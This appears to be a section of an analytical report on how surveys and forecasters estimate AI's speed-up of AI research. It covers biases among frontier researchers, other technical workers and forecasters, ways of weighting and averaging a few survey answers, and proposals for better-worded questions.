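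A forecaster who predicts RE-Bench scores well may still be unable to predict how much AI with those scores will speed up research. Participants in METR's pilot thought high RE-Bench scores would be weak evidence about acceleration, so a good record of predicting them covers only the easier part of the problem. Getting from a score to a progress multiplier also requires estimating how much labour the AI adds and how much progress that labour produces. No panel's forecasts of those steps have been scored against a measurement at a frontier company.

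The few scored forecasts of AI's effect on people's work don't show the same bias as those on benchmarks. Experts underestimated benchmark scores, but the specialists who forecast the result of METR's first trial were too optimistic about AI, so it would be a mistake to raise every expert forecast. However, forecasters also underestimated how fast AI companies' revenue would grow in 2025, according to the AI Futures Project's *Forecast how AI will progress in 2026*.

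Forecasts made before a controlled experiment would be a better test. *How Well Did Superforecasters and Experts Predict Wet Lab Skill Uplift* describes forecasts that the Forecasting Research Institute collected for a randomised trial by Active Site, which measured how much language models helped novices with molecular biology in a laboratory. An AI company could also collect forecasts before giving some of its research teams a new model.

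The AI Futures Project and AI Digest have added a question about uplift, the gain people get from using AI, to their survey for 2026. The answers' scores will depend on which measurement the organisers accept, because METR's second trial and its survey of technical workers gave very different figures.

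## Biases of frontier researchers, other respondents and forecasters

People who estimate how much AI speeds up research make different mistakes depending on their job. METR knows of only one study, its own first trial, that collected both survey answers and experimental results on the same measure from the same people. So for most biases, we have reasons to expect errors in a particular direction but little data on their size.

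### Frontier researchers

Frontier researchers know how long experiments wait for chips, and they use new models before anyone else. When Anthropic surveyed its staff about Mythos Preview, outsiders could not try the model, so, as Redwood Research points out, the survey was almost the only direct public evidence of the model's effect on research.

The best-supported bias in this group is that respondents report a labour speed-up when asked about progress, which makes their answers too high. Lifland judged that at least two of his respondents did this. He inferred it from their other answers and did not talk the question through with them, so this is weaker evidence than an interview.

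This mistake matters more as AI improves. Under the square-root rule, reporting a labour speed-up of 1.2 as progress overstates the progress multiplier by about 10 per cent, while reporting a speed-up of 4 overstates it by a factor of 2. Survey answers could therefore rise much faster than the actual multiplier even if respondents always interpret the question the same way.

Frontier researchers can also have a lot of money at stake. Forlini (2026), a reporter at Fortune, spoke to two former OpenAI employees who had made about $10 million in a day by selling shares. Shareholders gain if investors believe that AI is transforming the company's research. I think deliberate exaggeration is unlikely, since one answer on an internal form hardly affects the share price. Self-selection is more plausible, since people who doubt that AI will matter much are less likely to join an AI company or stay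 there. Either bias would raise the answers, but nobody appears to have tested for either.

Safety rules create pressure in the opposite direction, because a company may have to take expensive precautions if its staff say that a model can do a researcher's job. METR's *Review of "Risks from automated R&D" section in the Anthropic Risk Report* (2026) identifies several features of Anthropic's survey of 16 staff about Claude Opus 4.6 that could have lowered the answers. Anthropic named the form after a safety level and opened it by telling staff that their answers would help rule that level in or out. It put the key question in a table about capabilities "that we don't expect to see" within three months. It then followed up only with the five people whose answers implied a higher risk.

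The answer options could also hide disagreement. The lowest probability staff could give for the model replacing an entry-level researcher within three months was "unlikely", defined as below 50 per cent. If all 16 had thought the chance was 45 per cent, the result would have been the same as if they had all thought it was zero. Anthropic also told METR that one of the five never directly answered the question, so it was inaccurate to report that no participant thought the model met the threshold.

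METR's review shows how the survey could have lowered the answers, but it doesn't show that this happened. METR saw only summaries of the follow-up conversations and found no reason in them to suspect strong pressure.

Forecasters often recruit frontier researchers through people they know. Kokotajlo and Lifland, for example, surveyed friends at OpenAI and Google DeepMind. Friends have probably heard the forecasters' arguments, which should make their answers closer to the forecasters' own. The friends' median answer about the gap between the best and median researchers was 6.25, whereas the forecasters had guessed 4, so the friends did not simply repeat the forecasters' views. They could still share a general outlook with the forecasters, such as a belief that talent matters a great deal.

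AI Impacts has shown how to check for this kind of selection. In 2023 it invited about 20,000 researchers, everyone it could contact who had published at six leading venues, to take a survey described only as being about the future of AI progress. About 15 per cent took part. Critics suspected that people worried about AI had been more likely to reply, so AI Impacts looked separately at respondents who had thought little about the social effects of smarter-than-human machines. Their median probability of human extinction or a similar disaster was 5 per cent, the same as for the whole sample. A forecaster could likewise compare friends' speed-up estimates with those of colleagues who have no interest in forecasting.

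### Other technical workers

In the spring 2025 exchange about the multiplier of 1.05, Lifland predicted that people who were not frontier researchers would generally report higher speed-ups, because their work usually needs less compute, is sometimes on newer projects, and sometimes requires less expertise. The reader who had challenged him agreed.

The point about newer projects has the best support. He and colleagues found that AI raised output much more in recent code repositories than in older ones, and people at start-ups reported larger gains in METR's survey. The point about expertise is plausible because AI can help more when someone doesn't know the code or the field well, and the developers who were slower with AI in METR's first trial knew their projects very well. But nobody has compared people with different levels of expertise on the same project.

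Frontier staff also work outside their expertise. Anthropic surveyed 132 of its engineers and researchers and studied how staff used Claude Code. Its security team used Claude to analyse unfamiliar code, and its alignment and safety teams used it to build visual interfaces. Small fixes that staff said they would normally put off made up 8.6 per cent of Claude Code tasks. The difference between frontier researchers and everyone else may therefore be smaller than Lifland assumed, at least for coding.

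His point about compute applies only to questions about progress, because a labour speed-up excludes compute by definition. If AI doubled the labour of a safety researcher whose work has an exponent of 0.22 on compute, the value implied by the Slack poll, that work would go 2^0.78 = 1.72 times as fast. The same doubling would make a frontier researcher's work, with an exponent of 0.5 on compute, go 2^0.5 = 1.41 times as fast.

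The same difference explains why other technical workers understate how much losing compute would slow a frontier company. With a tenth of the chips, the safety researcher would still work at 0.6 times the usual speed, because reading, thinking and small experiments would continue much as before, while the frontier researcher would slow to 0.32 times. Both could describe their own jobs accurately, and a forecaster would go wrong only by applying the safety researcher's answers to a frontier company.

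Overstating the present speed-up and understating the harm from losing compute are both errors that raise a forecast of how fast automated research would go. Kokotajlo and Lifland lowered the poll's 0.6 to 0.4 to correct for the second error.

No survey appears to have tested Lifland's prediction. The reader planned to collect new answers using the original form, and Lifland sent the link, but no results seem to be public.

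The closest comparison is between the technical workers METR surveyed and the Anthropic staff who answered questions about Opus 4.6 at around the same time. The Anthropic median of 2 was below METR's median for speed (3) but no lower than its medians for value (1.4 to 2). If the Anthropic staff were thinking about speed, as METR suspects, outsiders reported larger gains, as Lifland predicted. If they were thinking about value, outsiders reported the same gain or a smaller one. METR would like to repeat its survey inside major AI companies, which would test Lifland's prediction properly if both groups answered the same questions in the same month.

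### Forecasters

Forecasters know the difference between labour and progress, but they have to guess facts that a company could look up. Kwa, for instance, estimates the labour speed-up at Anthropic from the company's reported eightfold rise in merged code. If researchers used to spend half their time coding, and AI helps only with code, a Cobb-Douglas function gives a speed-up of 8^0.5 = 2.83.

This result depends surprisingly little on how well code substitutes for other work. If code is a good substitute, researchers will spend more time coding, so a smaller gain in productivity per hour of coding is enough to produce eight times the code. If it is a poor substitute, they will spend less time coding, so AI must have sped up coding much more, and they will have more time for everything else. The two effects nearly cancel at a factor of 8, and the speed-up stays within 3 per cent of 2.83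 for any elasticity of substitution between 0.5 and 2.

However, the result depends heavily on the share of time that researchers used to spend coding. Kwa took one half because it was roughly the median answer of people he asked, so the estimate relies on an informal poll as well as company records. The speed-up would be 1.9 with a share of 30 per cent and 4.3 with a share of 70 per cent. Kwa acknowledges substantial uncertainty about the share. AI may also write longer code to do the same job. After a rough adjustment for this, based on METR's first trial, and assuming that AI helps less with important code, Kwa gets a speed-up of between 1.84 and 2.08.

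Kwa estimates about 2.5, although some of his METR colleagues disagree. Redwood Research had guessed 1.55 three months earlier, so Kwa's estimated gain was nearly three times as large (1.5 versus 0.55). Newer models could explain some of the difference. Anthropic's own data on working time and code quality would probably resolve much of it.

Lack of data also leaves more room for a forecaster's prior opinion. That opinion helped to lower the survey median of 1.2 to the 1.05 on the AI 2027 website, although we might expect people who forecast very rapid automation to raise the survey answers. Forecasters don't always keep their priors, however. If Kokotajlo and Lifland had kept their own guess of 4 for the gap between the best and median researchers, their factor for researcher quality would have been 2 instead of 2.5.

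Superforecasters are even further removed from AI research. In the pilot by METR (2025), they thought a threefold acceleration was much less likely than AI forecasting experts did. The forecast period has not ended, so we can't yet say which group was biased.

#### Does knowing about a bias correct it?

METR's staff, who know more than almost anyone about how people misjudge AI's help, reported the lowest value gains of any subgroup in METR's survey. METR gives four possible explanations. Its staff may have corrected their answers towards the truth or overcorrected them. They may also do different work from other participants, or be less able to switch to tasks where AI would help them most. METR leans weakly towards the first explanation.

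This cannot be determined from the survey, because nobody measured how much AI helped the staff that month. There is also more than one way to correct for the first trial's finding. Suppose a respondent feels that AI has halved the time their tasks take, making them twice as fast. Developers in the trial overestimated their time savings by about 40 percentage points, and subtracting 40 from 50 leaves a saving of 10 per cent, or 1.11 times normal speed. But they also overestimated their speed by a factor of about 1.5 (1.25 against an actual 0.84), and dividing 2 by that factor gives 1.34 times normal speed. The second method gives a speed gain three times as large as the first, and both methods may be unsuited to the tools of 2026.

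METR could test whether knowing about the trial lowers people's answers by describing the trial to a random half of participants before they answer. To test whether the lower answers were more accurate, it would also have to measure the speed-up for some of the participants.

### Should frontier researchers get by far the most weight?

Along with his prediction, Lifland said that forecasters should give frontier researchers by far the most weight. Whether he is right depends on the errors that members of each group share, because asking more members of a group does not reduce those errors.

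Suppose a forecaster has the five answers about the current multiplier and several hundred answers to the same question from other technical workers. Let B be the typical size of the error that other workers share, b the typical size of the error that frontier researchers share, and s the sampling error of the frontier average, all on a log scale. If these errors are independent and the larger group's sampling error is negligible, the most accurate weighted average gives frontier researchers a weight of

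w = B²/(B² + b² + s²)

From the spread of the five answers, s is about 0.11, or 12 per cent.

| Shared error of other workers | Shared error of frontier researchers | Weight on frontier researchers |
|---|---|---|
| 50% | None | 93% |
| 50% | 20% | 78% |
| 50% | 50% | 48% |
| 20% | 20% | 42% |

Lifland's rule therefore holds only if frontier researchers' shared error is much smaller than everyone else's. That was plausible in late 2024, when answers were so close to 1 that confusing labour with progress made little difference. The case for the rule would be much weaker with answers around 4. If both groups confuse labour with progress to the same extent, changing their weights will not remove the error.

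I would give frontier researchers most of the weight on how much work they get done and how much losing chips would set them back. On how labour converts into progress, I would judge answers more by the respondent's reasoning than by their employer.

### Averaging five answers

The next table compares three ways of averaging the five answers (1.05–1.1, 1.15, 1.2, 1.3 and 2), treating 1.05–1.1 as 1.075. The last column averages the gains, such as 0.2 for an answer of 1.2, then adds 1.

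| Answers included | Median | Geometric mean | 1 plus the geometric mean of the gains |
|---|---|---|---|
| All five | 1.20 | 1.31 | 1.23 |
| Without the lowest (a former frontier researcher) | 1.25 | 1.38 | 1.31 |
| Without the highest | 1.18 | 1.18 | 1.16 |

The gain is 50% larger by the geometric mean than by the median, almost entirely because one person answered 2. Without that answer, the two measures agree.

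METR suggests that a geometric mean may suit such data if people's errors are multiplicative, so that one person answers 50 per cent too high and another a third too low. But the errors could multiply either the whole speed-up or only the gain, which is the speed-up minus 1. If someone tends to double the gain, a true 1.2 becomes 1.4, and the last column is the better average. For speed-ups near 1, I would use the median, because it depends least on this assumption and on any one person. With so few answers, a forecaster should also report every one, as Lifland did.

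None of these averages is precise. Even if the five people were a random sample of frontier researchers, the range from their lowest answer to their highest, about 1.05 to 2, would have only a 94 per cent chance of containing the median for all frontier researchers. (The chance that all five fall on the same side of that median is 2 × (1/2)^5, or 6 per cent.) Shared errors and the recruitment of friends add further uncertainty.

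### Better questions

A survey should have separate questions about labour and progress. For labour, Redwood Research proposes asking how many times as fast everyone at the company would have to work, with no AI or only the AI of 2020, to be as productive as they are with their present tools. This wording fixes the baseline and covers meetings and thinking as well as code. A second version of the question is about having more staff instead of faster staff, and the answer should be a larger number.

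A survey can then ask about progress against the same baseline, with experiment compute held constant, and ask respondents how they got from one number to the other. Before sending out its surveys, AI Impacts asks test respondents to say aloud what they think each question means. This would probably have exposed the confusion between labour and progress.

Small changes in a question's wording can greatly change the answers. According to *A major flaw in the Forecasting Research Institute's "Longitudinal Expert AI Panel"* (2025), the wording of one question about existential risk in a 2023 survey changed respondents' estimates by a factor of 750,000. Wording is unlikely to change estimates of speed-ups nearly as much, but surveyors could easily check by giving random halves of a sample different versions. For questions about replacing researchers, METR recommends using neutral wording and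 either including an option such as "below 1 per cent" or letting respondents enter any percentage.

Forecasters should also publish their rules for correcting answers before they see the answers. For example, if someone gives the same number above 1 for labour and progress without explaining why compute would not limit progress, the forecaster could replace the progress figure with the square root of the labour figure and leave all other answers unchanged. A progress answer of 1.3 would then become 1.14. The square root may be the wrong conversion, but publishing the medians before and after the correction would let readers apply their own.

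METR advises asking managers, but managers have biases of their own. Imas's *What is the impact of AI on productivity?* cites a survey by the consulting firm BCG in which managers used AI at nearly twice the rate of front-line workers. In METR's survey, heavier users reported larger gains, and a manager who has paid for the tools may want to justify the cost. Asking both managers and their staff about the same team and comparing the answers would therefore be better.

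Such a comparison works only if both are estimating the same quantity. In February 2026 Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, said in a podcast that coding models gave a total speed-up of perhaps 15 to 20 per cent. In the survey about Opus 4.6, his staff's median estimate was a productivity gain of 100 per cent. If the staff meant labour and Amodei meant overall progress, the two figures hardly conflict. Under the square-root rule, doubling labour speeds up overall progress by 21 per cent if software accounts for half of that progress.

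Surveying the same people repeatedly, as METR hopes to do, would help separate changes in AI from differences between respondents. The AI Futures Project (2026) already tries to extract a trend from Anthropic's staff surveys. On its reading, their coding speed-up rose from 1.25 to 4 in seven months, so the gain (the speed-up minus 1) grew from 0.25 to 3, or about 3.6 doublings. The project accepts that staff probably overestimate the speed-up, but argues that the trend would remain unless this bias had grown a lot.

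That argument works if staff always overstate the gain by the same factor. If they always report twice the true gain, for example, the true gain still grew twelvefold. But the bias may well have grown, because easier coding leads people to take on tasks they would once have skipped. If 1.25 was accurate and the true figure is now 1.7, which is Greenblatt's private estimate for research labour as a whole, the gain has gone through only about 1.5 doublings. The project's forecaster allows for some of this uncertainty by using a doubling time of 5 months, although the raw survey figures imply about 2 months.

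Redwood Research would like a third party to survey employees, managers and company leaders, which would also make results comparable between companies. But outsiders depend on the company for access. When METR reviewed Anthropic's risk report, Anthropic had the right to veto publication of the whole review. Anthropic redacted nothing and METR published its criticisms, but METR wants future agreements to let companies remove only sensitive information.
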